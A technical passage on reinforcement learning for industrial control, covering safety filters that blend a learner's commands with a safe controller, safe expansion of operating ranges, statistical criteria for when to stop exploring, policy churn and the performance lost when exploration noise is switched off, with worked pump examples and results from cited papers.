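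Crediting the proposed action also has a drawback. Many different proposals end in the same executed command, so the learner can't tell which way to improve. Cao and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. A safe controller kept the cart near the centre and took over whenever the system came close to its limits. The learner's target was at the centre, or 0.1 or 0.2 metres from it. With the target off-centre, takeovers fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, while the errors in the learner's value estimates rose sharply and its performance stopped improving.

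Oh and colleagues, by contrast, found that learners behind a filter matched or beat unfiltered ones. The results probably differ because Oh's filter approximated the largest possible safe set, so it had little need to intervene once the learner behaved sensibly, while Cao and colleagues' filter used a smaller region and its safe controller pulled the cart away from the learner's goal. An engineer can check for such interference on a plant by counting how often the filter intervenes. If the count stops falling while the learner is still far from good performance, the filter is probably holding back learning.

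### Blending instead of switching

Cao and colleagues propose a gradual filter, called AutoSafe, that mixes the two commands:

a = (1 − λ)·a_learner + λ·a_safe

The weight λ depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The learner adjusts p during training. The smaller p is, the earlier the safe controller intervenes. Suppose the learner sets the pump speed to 40 percent with exploration noise of 5 points, and the safe controller would set it to 80 percent. At half the margin and p = 1, the safe controller's weight λ is 0.38, so the pump runs at about 55 percent with noise of 3.1 points. With p = 5, λ is only 0.08. At the boundary, the safe controller has full control and there is no exploration noise.

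The table gives average results from five simulated runs, with return first and the number of safety violations second.

| Task | No protection | Hard switching | Barrier function | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 479 / 74 | 385 / 0 | 448 / 44 | 478 / 0 |
| Glucose control | −155 / 24 | −124 / 0 | −143 / 13 | −131 / 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 / 2,437 | 17.5 / 50 | 132 / 877 | 741 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 602 / 1,896 | 1,881 / 0.2 | 13 / 17,502 | 2,015 / 0 |

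Blending made the largest difference on the quadrotor. Hard switching did slightly better on glucose control, and on the four-legged robot the two differed by less than the variation between runs. A barrier function with a correct model should not produce thousands of violations, so those columns mostly measure how well Cao and colleagues' barrier fitted each task.

Cao and colleagues also tested AutoSafe in three runs on a physical cart-pole that made 50 decisions a second. It learned safely, and as training went on, its performance improved and the weight on the safe controller fell. A cart-pole is small and well understood, and engineers can calculate the certified safe controller that AutoSafe requires. The researchers expect exploration and performance to suffer if the model is inaccurate or too conservative. Because the noise fades near the boundary, the learner gathers the least information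 there, which matters in plants that are cheapest to run close to a limit.

### Widening the region known to be safe

An overcautious filter can become less restrictive as measurements accumulate. Suppose the water is at 74 °C when the pump runs at 60 percent, the limit is 80 °C, and the engineers know that slowing the pump by one point never raises the temperature by more than 0.5 °C. Any speed down to 48 percent is then safe. They try 48 and measure 77.6 °C, which makes 43.2 percent safe. At 43.2 they measure 79.0 °C, which makes 41.2 percent safe. Each step is shorter than the last, and the learner approaches the true boundary without crossing it. If the temperature actually rises by 0.8 °C per point below 50 percent, the first step may still be safe while a later one is not.

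Recent methods apply the same idea to whole policies, using a learned model with uncertainty bounds. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, starts from the cautious policy described above. It assigns a cost to unwanted events and limits the expected total cost of an episode to a budget d. At each step it lets the learner's action through if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q_c(s, a) < d

and otherwise the cautious policy acts. Here Q_c is the predicted cost of taking the action and following the cautious policy afterwards, plus a penalty for every step on which the model is uncertain. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, the model predicts 3 more, and the penalty is 2 (all discounted). The total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over. When more data has cut the penalty to 0.5, the total is 9.5 and the learner may try the same action.

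Between episodes, the learner practises in the model. A practice run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have stepped in, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there. The learner therefore does best by finding safe behaviour that collects more reward than the cautious policy. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain makes it collect the data that widens the safe region.

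With probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This guarantee requires a cautious policy that is safe, known limits on how sharply the system can respond, and uncertainty bounds that contain the true system. The practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. Nobody has proved that bounds based on this disagreement contain the true system, so the evidence for this version is experimental. Wendl and colleagues tested it on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five runs, it started from a policy trained in a simulator, roughly doubled that policy's reward, and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

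*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) replaces the uncertainty penalty with a set of randomly drawn models. The learner may use a policy only if its expected cost stays within a slightly reduced budget on every model. As data arrives, the algorithm adjusts the models to agree with it, and more policies qualify. To ensure exploration, each policy must also pass through states with at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the greedy policy already does so, the learner uses it. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets this requirement.

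The safety proof requires enough random models that at least one is close to the truth. If a random model has a 5 percent chance of being close for one state variable, 59 models give 95 percent confidence. For four variables the chance is 0.05⁴, and the same confidence takes about 480,000 models. Vignola, Lee and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those cases.

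In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the method stayed within the limits, but a version that checked only the average model did not. In three runs on the same kind of race car, which began with recorded data from the real car, the method improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. The version that relied on an average estimate had higher costs.

The cost in that test was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. A limit on expected cost permits some collisions as long as they are few or light on average. That is acceptable for a model car, but much less so for a machine that one hard impact can destroy. Both methods also need the system to return to a starting point after each episode. A person can carry a car back to the start, but a cooling plant cannot be reset every few minutes. Both groups list learning without resets as an open problem.

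Step-by-step widening also cannot cross an unsafe gap between safe ranges. Vignola, Lee and colleagues guarantee a policy that is nearly optimal only among those the learner can reach from its starting policies through a series of small changes, each of them safe. Suppose the pump runs well between 40 and 60 percent, shakes its mounting dangerously between 65 and 70, and would be most efficient at 80. The learner widens its range to the edge of the vibration but never reaches 80, however long it explores. Engineers who suspect such a gap have to test the far side separately, for example by taking the pump through the bad range quickly during commissioning.

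## Deciding when the estimates are good enough to stop exploring

Exploring within limits still uses energy, wears the equipment and takes time, so engineers want to stop once more trials would barely improve the estimates. The convergence theorems for Q-learning don't identify that point, because they assume that the trials never end. A more practical goal is *near convergence*, meaning that the remaining errors in the estimates are too small to change which action the controller chooses, or too small to matter if they do. Engineers can check both conditions with short calculations.

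### Errors smaller than half the action gap

Suppose the action gap in some state is Δ and every estimate there is off by less than Δ/2. The greedy action is then the best one, because

estimate for the best action > its true value − Δ/2  
estimate for any other action < (true value of the best action − Δ) + Δ/2

and the two right-hand sides are equal. For the pump, with its gap of 0.2, the errors have to stay below 0.1, or about one percent of its action values.

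Engineers don't know the true gap in value between the best action and the next best, but they can use the gap between the estimates. If no estimate is off by more than e, and the highest estimate leads the next by more than 2e, the greedy action is the best one. The test has to hold in each state separately, so a controller can pass it at medium load and fail it at high load. It is also stricter than necessary, since an error that raises all the estimates equally leaves their order unchanged.

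The gaps between action values are smaller for controllers that act more often. Running the pump at high speed for one minute lowers the value by 0.2. If the controller chose a speed every second, one second at high speed would lower it by about 0.003, and the estimation errors would have to stay below 0.0017 on a total value that is still about 10.

### What the remaining errors can cost

If some errors are too large for the half-gap rule, the next question is how much reward they can cost. Suppose every estimate in every state is within e of the true value. The greedy action's estimate may be e too high and the best action's e too low, so the greedy action is at most 2e worse than the best. A controller that gives up 2e at every step loses a discounted total of

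2e + γ·2e + γ²·2e + … = 2e / (1 − γ)

With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the limit on lost reward is 10. The pump's total discounted reward is also about 10, so a greedy policy could earn nothing and still satisfy the bound. But under the half-gap rule, the greedy policy still picks the best action in any state where the gap is above 0.1.

The bound is loose because it assumes the worst possible mistake at every step. A tighter version counts only the minutes in which the highest estimate exceeds the second highest by 2e or less, since the greedy action is certainly the best in every other minute. If the greedy policy spends 5 percent of its (discounted) time in these minutes, it loses at most 5 percent of 10, or 0.5. Engineers can count these minutes by running recorded states through the controller, provided the records resemble what the greedy policy will encounter.

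Both calculations need a reliable value for e, and the training software doesn't supply one. It reports how far each estimate is from its update target, but that target contains other estimates that may be just as wrong.

### How many trials it takes

For a choice between two settings with no changing state, Hoeffding's inequality turns a number of trials into a limit on the error. If n independent rewards all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For two settings, the chance that at least one average is that far off is at most twice as large. Setting this to 5 percent, and ε to half the gap, gives

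n = ln(80) / (2ε²) = 2·ln(80) / Δ²

trials of each setting. A gap of 0.1 takes 877 trials each and a gap of 0.02 takes about 21,900. At one trial a minute, that is 15 hours or 15 days for each setting.

Plant data usually aren't independent. A hot afternoon affects hundreds of consecutive minutes, so each minute adds little new information. If the correlation between one minute's reward and the next is ρ, and it shrinks by a factor of ρ with each additional minute between them, an average needs about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as many trials to be as precise as one from independent trials. For ρ = 0.9 the factor is 19.

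| Action gap | Trials of each setting | Time for each, independent rewards | Time for each, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 220 | 3.7 hours | 2.9 days |
| 0.1 | 877 | 15 hours | 12 days |
| 0.02 | 21,911 | 15 days | 289 days |

If one setting ran for 12 days and then the other for 12 days, differences in weather between the two periods would affect the comparison. Alternating between the settings every hour or so exposes both to similar conditions. Engineers should discard the data from the first few minutes after each change, when the water temperature still reflects the previous speed.

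Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent increases the number of trials from 877 to 1,659, whereas halving the gap always quadruples it. Adding states can require far more trials. If the pump has three speeds and 200 separate operating conditions, with a gap of 0.1 in each, 95 percent confidence in all 600 averages takes about 2,020 trials for each average. That adds up to 1.2 million minutes, or 2.3 years, even if the rewards are independent and the conditions come up equally often. A controller can need far fewer trials if results in one condition carry over to others, but then the guarantee depends on how well they carry over.

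The number of trials needed also grows with the square of the reward range. If a rare shutdown has a reward of −500, the range is about 500 instead of 1, and the formula requires 250,000 times as many trials. Estimating full action values from the total discounted reward after each trial also widens the range. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, these totals can lie anywhere between 0 and 100, which multiplies the number of trials by 10,000. These figures are worst cases because real totals vary much less, but a few hundred trials still provide little information about rare events or long-delayed effects.

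### Watching the results as they arrive

The formula assumes that the engineers fix the number of trials in advance. If they check the averages every minute and stop as soon as one setting looks clearly better, they give chance many opportunities to mislead them. One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the checks, allowing the nth check an error probability of 0.05/(n(n + 1)). These probabilities add up to 5 percent however long the comparison lasts. The engineers stop when the lead exceeds

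2·√( ln(80·n(n + 1)) / (2n) )

where n is the number of trials of each setting so far. If the observed lead is close to the true gap, the rule stops after about 110 trials each for a gap of 0.5, 900 for a gap of 0.2, and 4,200 for a gap of 0.1. It needs more trials than a plan made with the right gap in mind, but the engineers don't have to guess the gap, and they stop early when the difference is large. Checking once a day instead of once a minute reduces the extra cost.

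### How long the equipment will keep running

More trials are worthwhile only if the equipment runs long enough afterwards to benefit from the better choice. *Explore-then-commit* makes this trade-off explicit by having the controller try each of two settings m times, then run the one with the higher average reward for the rest of its operating time.

Suppose the rewards have normally distributed noise with variance 1, the gap is Δ, and T steps remain in total. The trials of the worse setting lose mΔ. The difference between the two averages has variance 2/m, so the worse setting comes out ahead with probability at most exp(−mΔ²/4), and that mistake costs at most TΔ. The expected loss is therefore at most

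mΔ + TΔ·exp(−mΔ²/4)

which is smallest at

m = (4/Δ²) · ln(TΔ²/4)

For a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 steps, m is about 461, so the comparison takes 9 percent of the steps. The expected loss is at most 112, compared with 1,000 for picking a setting at random. This m is larger than necessary because the bound overestimates the probability of a mistake. Using the exact normal distribution instead gives a best m of about 280.

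| Steps remaining, one a minute | Trials of each setting, gap 0.2 | Trials of each setting, gap 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (17 hours) | 231 | 0 |
| 10,000 (7 days) | 461 | 0 |
| 525,600 (1 year) | 857 | about 39,600 |
| 5,256,000 (10 years) | 1,087 | about 62,600 |

The zeros mean that, by the formula, no number of trials is worth running, so the engineers may as well pick either setting. For the larger gap, the formula justifies less than five times as many trials for a ten-year life as for a single day's operation. If switching between settings causes wear worth 0.5 for each pair of trials, the 461 falls to 336.

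The formula requires the gap, which is what the engineers are trying to find out, and exploration stops after m trials even if the results are still close. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore proved in 2016 that, for two settings with normally distributed rewards, explore-then-commit cannot reach the lowest possible long-run regret. The rule based on the lead avoids both weaknesses of the formula, but with explore-then-commit, operators know in advance when the trials will end.

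### Accepting a near-tie

Suppose the engineers plan for a gap of 0.2 between two settings and run 461 trials of each, but the true gap is 0.02. They will pick the worse setting 38 percent of the time, though that mistake loses only 0.02 a step, or about 180 over the remaining 9,078 steps. As the gap Δ shrinks, the number of trials needed to separate the settings grows in proportion to 1/Δ², while the loss per step from picking the worse one falls in proportion to Δ.

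Engineers can therefore start from the smallest loss they care about. After 877 independent trials of each setting, the one with the higher average is at most 0.1 a minute worse than the other, with 95 percent confidence, whatever the true gap. If that loss is acceptable, they can stop exploring without knowing which setting is better.

The acceptable gap between two settings depends on how long the plant will run. A gap of 0.02 a minute adds up to about 10,500 a year, roughly what a setting that earns 0.5 a minute produces in two weeks. Finding the better setting would take a month of trials, but these would lose only about 440 because the two settings perform almost equally. If the plant has years left to run, continuing the comparison is probably worthwhile, provided both settings are safe and switching between them is harmless. Accepting the tie makes more sense if the plant will soon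 change or each trial carries a risk.

Two settings that tie in reward may still differ in bearing wear or distance from a trip point. If the reward leaves these out, engineers can use them to break the tie.

### A flat reward curve

Engineers often skip these calculations and look at the training record. The most common sign of convergence is a reward curve that has stopped rising, but a stuck learner produces the same curve. In the earlier example with two pump settings, the greedy learner that settled on the worse one earns an average of 0.5 a minute for as long as it runs.

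A curve can also look flat while the policy behind it gets better and worse. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on seven simulated tasks, 30 times per task, with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly). They tested each intermediate policy from 500 starting states and measured how far the latest policy had fallen below the best one so far, on a scale where 0 means no fall and 1 means a fall to the average of all policies so far or lower. The median ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-lander task to 0.44 on a two-legged walker.

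They also compared three ways of choosing which policy to keep: the last one, the one with the best recent training rewards, and the one that did best in separate test episodes. Even after performance had levelled off, the policy chosen by separate testing beat the last policy in 81 to 100 percent of comparisons, and the percentage was higher in runs where the last policy's performance had fallen further. It beat the policy chosen by training rewards in 86 to 91 percent. Training rewards tend to overestimate a policy's performance, partly because the learner has already adjusted the policy to the same data.

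In 20 of 21 combinations of task and training phase, the last policy typically recovered more than three quarters of the achievable improvement. Separate testing also used about 20 percent more interaction, which is easy to provide in a simulator but means extra operating time on a plant. All the results come from one learning method. They support testing several saved policies, but they don't show how much a particular plant would lose by keeping the last one.

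### Small updates

Estimates that have almost stopped changing may be accurate, but the designers may instead have reduced the step size, or the controller may no longer take the action whose estimate is wrong. An overestimate that has built up from state to state is also hard to notice, because the updates are close to zero once it settles.

A neural network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports this for two standard methods, DQN and Rainbow, when the task kept changing. Only a tiny fraction of the networks' units still produced a non-zero output, so the networks could hardly adapt. A different type of unit reduced the problem, but the controllers still did not reuse past experience effectively.

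In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained controllers on three simulated tasks with noisy measurements and actions, and found that the loss of the ability to learn was most pronounced early in training. Noise could speed up this loss on harder tasks but help prevent it on easier ones. Real sensors are noisy, so a controller whose updates shrink within the first weeks may have a network that is losing its ability to learn. Engineers can check by training a copy of the network on new targets, such as recorded data with a changed reward, and seeing whether it learns them about as fast as a fresh network.

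### Agreement among copies

The chiller controller measured uncertainty by how much networks trained on the same data disagreed. Disagreement is a useful warning, because networks that start from different random weights often give different estimates for actions missing from the data. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because all the networks learn from the same chance results. If the better pump setting failed in its only trial, ten networks that fit the data well will all estimate its reward at about 0, when the true average is 0.7.

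Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tie the temperature itself to such disagreement. For two softmax policies in the same state, they prove that if D is the largest difference between the two sets of action values, a temperature of at least

τ = D/κ

keeps the KL divergence between the policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at or below 2κ. With κ = 0.1, a disagreement of 0.2 gives a temperature of 2, and a disagreement of 0.01 gives a temperature of 0.1. Their practical method trains two networks on shared data within a single run, and uses their disagreement in place of the difference between separate runs. On 18 simulated tasks, separately trained controllers ended up with far more similar policies, while their rewards stayed about the same if κ's counterpart in the method was not too small.

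Exploration can end almost immediately if the temperature falls automatically as the networks' value estimates converge. Hussing and colleagues point out that both networks may give values near zero early in training because neither has yet been trained on a reward, and the temperature would then collapse. They prevent this with a minimum temperature that a separate rule adjusts. They also found that the difference between the estimates can take a long time to vanish, and say it is not yet clear when its disappearance is a suitable criterion for stopping.

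Agreement between runs that each collected their own data is better evidence of good estimates than agreement between runs that shared data, because one run's unlucky trial probably won't recur in the others. Engineers can rarely do several such runs on a plant, but they can do them in a simulator. Runs may also disagree when nothing is wrong, because a task can have several equally good solutions.

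### Policy churn

Greedy actions can also keep changing long after performance has stopped improving. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues studied controllers that learn Atari video games with DQN and related methods, which estimate action values with a deep neural network. They found that a single update, computed from as few as 32 recorded steps, changed the greedy action in about 10 percent of all states. Late in training, when performance had levelled off, each update still changed it in about 5 percent. In their survey of more than 50 practitioners, the median guess was that it takes 1,000 updates to change the greedy action in 10 percent of states.

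They traced this churn mainly to the combination of shared weights and noisy updates. A deep network shares its weights across all states, so an update for a few states shifts the estimates for the rest, and noisy updates make these shifts large. When they froze all but the last layer, churn dropped sharply. Small action gaps add to the churn because a small shift is then enough to change the order of the actions. A learning method that artificially widens the gaps reduced churn considerably.

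Many policy changes are harmless. In a game, it often makes no difference which way the player steers while falling, so the policy can change in many states without losing any points. A pump that keeps switching between two nearly equal speeds also loses little reward, but the switching wears it out.

Churn is another reason a temperature of zero may not end exploration while a network is still learning. Schaul and colleagues trained controllers with ε set to zero after the first 2 percent of training, and many did about as well as they did with random trials, because the changing greedy policy kept trying different actions. When the controllers also acted on an older copy of the network that changed only occasionally, performance collapsed in most games. On a live system, engineers can't count on churn to produce only safe or informative actions.

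Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, also observed churn in PPO, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, which are common in robotics and other continuous control. They argue that changes in the value network cause changes in the policy network, and vice versa, because each trains on the other's output. Penalising changes in the networks' outputs for states outside the current batch reduced churn and often improved learning, although for TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic the penalty helped much more when applied to the policy than to the values.

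Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, uses a related measure to judge how settled a controller is. Every 50 updates, the software calculates the share of 2,048 recent states whose greedy action has changed. Averaged over ten Atari games, this share fell during training, and Park's method responds to the fall by using larger batches. In the 2022 experiments, however, churn dropped late in training for only one of the two controllers.

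Because of churn, it matters exactly when engineers freeze the policy on a live system. If one more update would change the greedy action in 5 percent of the states the pump encounters, two policies saved one update apart would choose different speeds in about 72 of the 1,440 minutes in a day. Engineers can compare several recent versions on the same recorded states and estimate the loss wherever they differ. If the versions differ only in near-ties, any of them may do. If the estimated loss from their differences exceeds the acceptable loss, the estimates are not yet good enough to freeze the policy.

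Low churn is reassuring only if the controller has tried the alternatives. The learner that locked onto the worse pump setting never changes its greedy action, so its churn is zero.

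## What changes when the exploration noise is switched off

Some learning methods estimate how well the controller does while it explores, so the policy they produce suits a controller that keeps making random moves. Even if those estimates are accurate, a different policy may be better once engineers freeze the learned policy and remove the randomness, and its performance sometimes becomes much worse.

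### Cliff walking

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) illustrates this with a grid of four rows and twelve columns. A walker starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right one. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, but stepping onto the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the walker back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. A safer route along the top row takes 17.

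They compare Q-learning with a rule called Sarsa, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning updates an estimate using the best action in the next state. Sarsa uses the action a′ that the controller actually takes there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Next to the cliff, a′ is sometimes a random step over the edge, so Sarsa's estimates for those squares include the falls. Q-learning's estimates leave them out, because they are calculated as if the walker will choose well from the next step on. In Sutton and Barto's example, Q-learning therefore learns the route along the edge and Sarsa learns the safer path. The table gives approximate average scores for the two routes under epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, calculated from the rules of the grid.

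| Learning rule and route | Steps without exploration | Average score while exploring | Score once exploration stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, along the edge | 13 | about −50 | −13 |
| Sarsa, along the top | 17 | about −22 | −17 |

The Q-learning walker on the edge falls about once in every three attempts while it explores. An engineer comparing the two controllers during training would choose Sarsa's, but Q-learning's would be better once exploration ended.

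If Sarsa's policy is frozen, the walker stays on the top row. Letting Sarsa keep learning while it acts greedily changes little, because a walker that stays away from the edge never corrects the low value estimates left by earlier falls.

Reducing ε gradually works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Sarsa converges to the values of the exploring policy if ε is fixed, but reaches the optimal values under a GLIE schedule, such as ε = 1/n on the nth visit to a state. In the grid, the edge route becomes the better of the two even for an exploring walker once ε drops below about 1.5 percent. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) warns that reducing ε too fast can make a related method settle early on a poor policy.

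*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) tested a rule called G-learning, which favours routes far from the cliff early in learning. At ε = 0.1, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than an algorithm closely related to Sarsa.

The longer path can still be better on a live system. If wind pushes the walker over the edge more than about four times in a thousand steps, the top row is better even without exploration. Q-learning accounts for such pushes if they occurred during training, but a simulator may not include them.

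*Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) proves that a policy whose actions are replaced by random ones with probability α performs exactly as it would without noise on a different system, whose responses and rewards are a mixture of those of the intended action and those of a random one. Switching off the noise is therefore equivalent to moving the policy from that mixed system to the real one.

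### A limit on the loss for smooth systems

*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much performance a controller with continuous commands, such as a variable pump speed, can lose when its exploration noise is switched off. The paper studies policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in whatever direction seems to raise the reward. During training, the controller adds noise of standard deviation σ to each command, and at the end the engineers remove it.

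Two other quantities set the limit. The number of commands that the controller sends at each step is d. The sensitivity L is the most that the total reward can change if every command in a run shifts by one unit, including the effects on later states. With four commands and σ = 0.1, the noise moves the combined command by at most about √4 × 0.1 = 0.2 units on average. If L is 2, a policy's total reward with noise therefore differs from its total without noise by at most 0.4. In general, the difference is at most

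L · √d · σ

Training picks the policy that does best with noise. The noise may make that policy look better than it is by up to 0.4, and may make the best noiseless policy look worse by up to 0.4. The chosen policy can therefore end up 0.8 behind the best noiseless one, or in general

2 · L · √d · σ

Montenegro and colleagues also construct a system on which the loss is at least 0.28·L·√d·σ, which is 0.112 here. Any general upper limit on the loss therefore cannot shrink faster than in proportion to σ, but the loss on a particular plant may be much smaller.

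In the linear pump model, exploration noise raises the average cost by (1 + b²P)σ², where P is the cost without noise. This increase grows with P, so the gain with the smallest P is best with or without noise. Switching the noise off only removes the extra cost.

For a rough estimate on another pump, suppose a constant shift of one percentage point in speed changes the reward by at most 0.001 a minute. With γ = 0.99, L is then 0.1 per point. Exploration noise of 5 points can cause a loss of at most 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.0, a tenth of the pump's total discounted reward. In the worst case, though, L grows as 1/(1 − γ)² because an early command changes many later states. The limit on the loss can then be too loose to use.

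Some methods randomise the policy's parameters once per run instead of randomising every command, so the commands within a run contain no jitter. The same formulas hold, with d as the number of parameters and L as the sensitivity to those parameters. A linear policy that turns 50 sensor readings into 12 commands has at least 600 parameters, so √d is at least 24, compared with 3.5 when the noise is added to the 12 commands.

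### Why engineers don't simply train with very little noise

A smaller σ reduces the loss but slows learning, because the learner works out which way to adjust the policy by comparing the rewards of different commands. With a standard deviation of 5 points, typical trials of the pump change the reward by about 0.005. With 0.5 points, they change it by about 0.0005, while the ordinary variation in reward stays the same. Detecting a difference one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many trials.

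Montenegro and colleagues turn this into rates for how the required number of samples grows as engineers demand a smaller gap to the best policy:

| Training method | Samples grow as | Halving the gap multiplies the samples by |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise; the noiseless policy may lose a further 3·L·√d·σ | 1/gap³ | 8 |
| Noise reduced to match the gap, very smooth system | 1/gap⁵ | 32 |
| Noise reduced to match the gap, less smooth system | 1/gap⁷ | 128 |

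To reach the best noiseless policy, they set σ to the gap divided by 6·L·√d. With L = 2, d = 4 and a gap of 0.1, this gives σ = 0.0042, which is 1/24 of the noise in the example above. By their formula for very smooth systems, training to the same accuracy then takes 24² = 576 times as many samples. They use this value to prove that reaching the best noiseless policy is possible, and don't recommend it as a practical setting.

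The guarantees also assume that training can't get stuck at a policy much worse than the best one, and that σ stays fixed throughout. Many practical methods learn σ along with the policy, and Montenegro and colleagues point out that none of the known guarantees of this kind for the basic method hold in that case.

The experiments used simulated robots, trained on three movement tasks with noise variances from 0.01 to 100. The difference between noisy and noiseless performance grew with the noise, as the theory predicts. But the best noiseless policies came from training with intermediate variances of 1 or 10, depending on the task and on where the noise entered. Each training run used 200,000 attempts of 100 or 200 steps. At one decision a minute, the pump would need at least 38 years for a single run, so this comparison should be done in a simulator.

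### Hard limits break the smoothness assumption

These results all assume that a small change in a command causes only a small change in reward and in what the equipment does next. That's false at a trip point, where one more degree or one percentage point less speed shuts the machine down. No finite L exists in that case, so the formulas give no limit on the loss.

Suppose the pump trips below 40 percent speed, each trip subtracts 500 from the reward, and each point of speed reduction adds 0.001 a minute. With exploration noise of 5 points, the best average speed is about 63 percent, because anything lower makes trips too likely. Without noise, the pump could run just above 40 percent. A policy frozen when the noise is switched off stays at 63 percent and loses up to 0.023 a minute, about a quarter of the ordinary reward. Some of that margin is worth keeping in case the trip point shifts.

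A noisy policy can also perform badly once the noise stops. Suppose a pump is most efficient at 50 percent speed and loses 0.001·(speed − 50)² a minute at other speeds, but its mounting vibrates between 49 and 51 percent, which adds a loss of 1 a minute. With noise of 10 points, the best average speed is still 50, because the pump spends only 8 percent of its time in the vibrating band. The average loss is 0.18 a minute. When the engineers remove the noise, the pump stays at 50 percent and loses 1.0 a minute, although it would lose almost nothing at 51.1 percent.

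Random variation in the plant can blur a trip point enough to make the average reward smooth, but the formula's limit may still be too loose to be useful. If the trip speed varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected loss near it changes by up to 200 per point. For a single decision with noise of 5 points, the limit is then 2 × 200 × 5 = 2,000, while the total discounted reward is only about 10. Engineers therefore can't rely on these theorems for equipment that operates near a trip point, and have to run the noiseless policy in a simulator that includes the trip.

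### Keeping within limits without the noise

Some limits apply to a total over time, such as the expected amount of overheating. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) provides theory for this case. Each step has a reward and one or more costs between 0 and 1, and the expected discounted total of each cost must stay below a limit b.

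The algorithm gives each limit a multiplier λ, which it raises while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers while the policy is within it. The policy learns to maximise reward minus the sum of each limit's excess times its multiplier. A small penalty of strength ω keeps the multipliers from growing too large.

Measured by this combined objective, the loss from removing the noise is at most

2 · (1 + sum of the prices) · L · √d · σ

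where L is now the largest sensitivity among the reward and the costs. If the prices add up to 3, the earlier limit of 0.8 becomes 3.2. High prices mean that the limits are costly to respect, so a small shift in the policy matters more.

A policy that stays within a limit while exploring may exceed it once the noise is switched off. Removing the noise can change the cost total by up to L·√d·σ, so the engineers have to train against a stricter limit. If the limit b is 5, and L, d and σ are 2, 4 and 0.1 as before, the noisy policy must stay below 5 − 0.4 = 4.6. If training leaves an error of e, the policy may also exceed the limit it was trained against by up to 4e + ωλ on average. With e = 0.05, ω = 0.01 and λ = 3, that is another 0.23, so the engineers should train against a limit of 4.37.

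The margin covers only an expected total, so a safety filter is still needed to enforce a trip limit that applies every minute. The calculation also depends on the smoothness assumption.

The theory compares the result with the best noiseless policy, which may be worse than the best random one when there are limits on averages. Suppose an economical setting earns 1.0 a minute and adds 0.2 to the overheating cost, a cautious setting earns 0.6 and adds nothing, and the average cost must not exceed 0.1. Choosing either setting at random with equal probability earns 0.8 on average and just meets the limit. A controller that always uses the same setting must use the cautious one, which earns 0.6. Alternating between the settings every minute also earns 0.8 without randomness, but the controller must remember its last choice.

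Another option is to learn a noiseless policy without ever adding noise, relying on the plant's own randomness for exploration. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Rozada and colleagues that does this for a single limit. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/gap¹⁸, so halving the gap multiplies the samples by 262,144. It may also explore too little on plants with little randomness.

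### When the training objective itself rewards randomness

Many methods, including Soft Actor-Critic, encourage exploration by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. Researchers call this *entropy regularisation*. Each step then earns

r + τ · H, where H = −Σ π(a | s) · ln π(a | s)

The entropy H is 0 when the policy always takes the same action and ln K when it takes all K actions equally often. The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The pump has three speeds, so the bonus can reach 1.10·τ a minute. At τ = 0.1 that is 0.11, slightly more than the reward for an ordinary minute of good operation.

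The bonuses add up to at most

τ · ln K / (1 − γ)

Training maximises the reward plus the bonus, so the resulting policy can fall short of the best ordinary reward by at most this total. The same limit applies if the controller then always takes the greedy action under the estimates learned with the bonus. Under those estimates, the greedy action is at most τ·ln K worse in each state than the softmax with its bonus, and these losses add up to the same total.

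With γ = 0.99, the limit on the pump's lost reward is 110·τ. At τ = 0.1 the limit is 11, more than the pump's total reward of about 10, and at τ = 0.01 it is 1.1. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a τ of about 0.0009. With the 81 combinations of settings in Lademann and colleagues' heating network, the limit would be 439·τ. The formula doesn't apply directly to a continuous speed, because there is no number of settings K, and the entropy depends on the units and can be negative.

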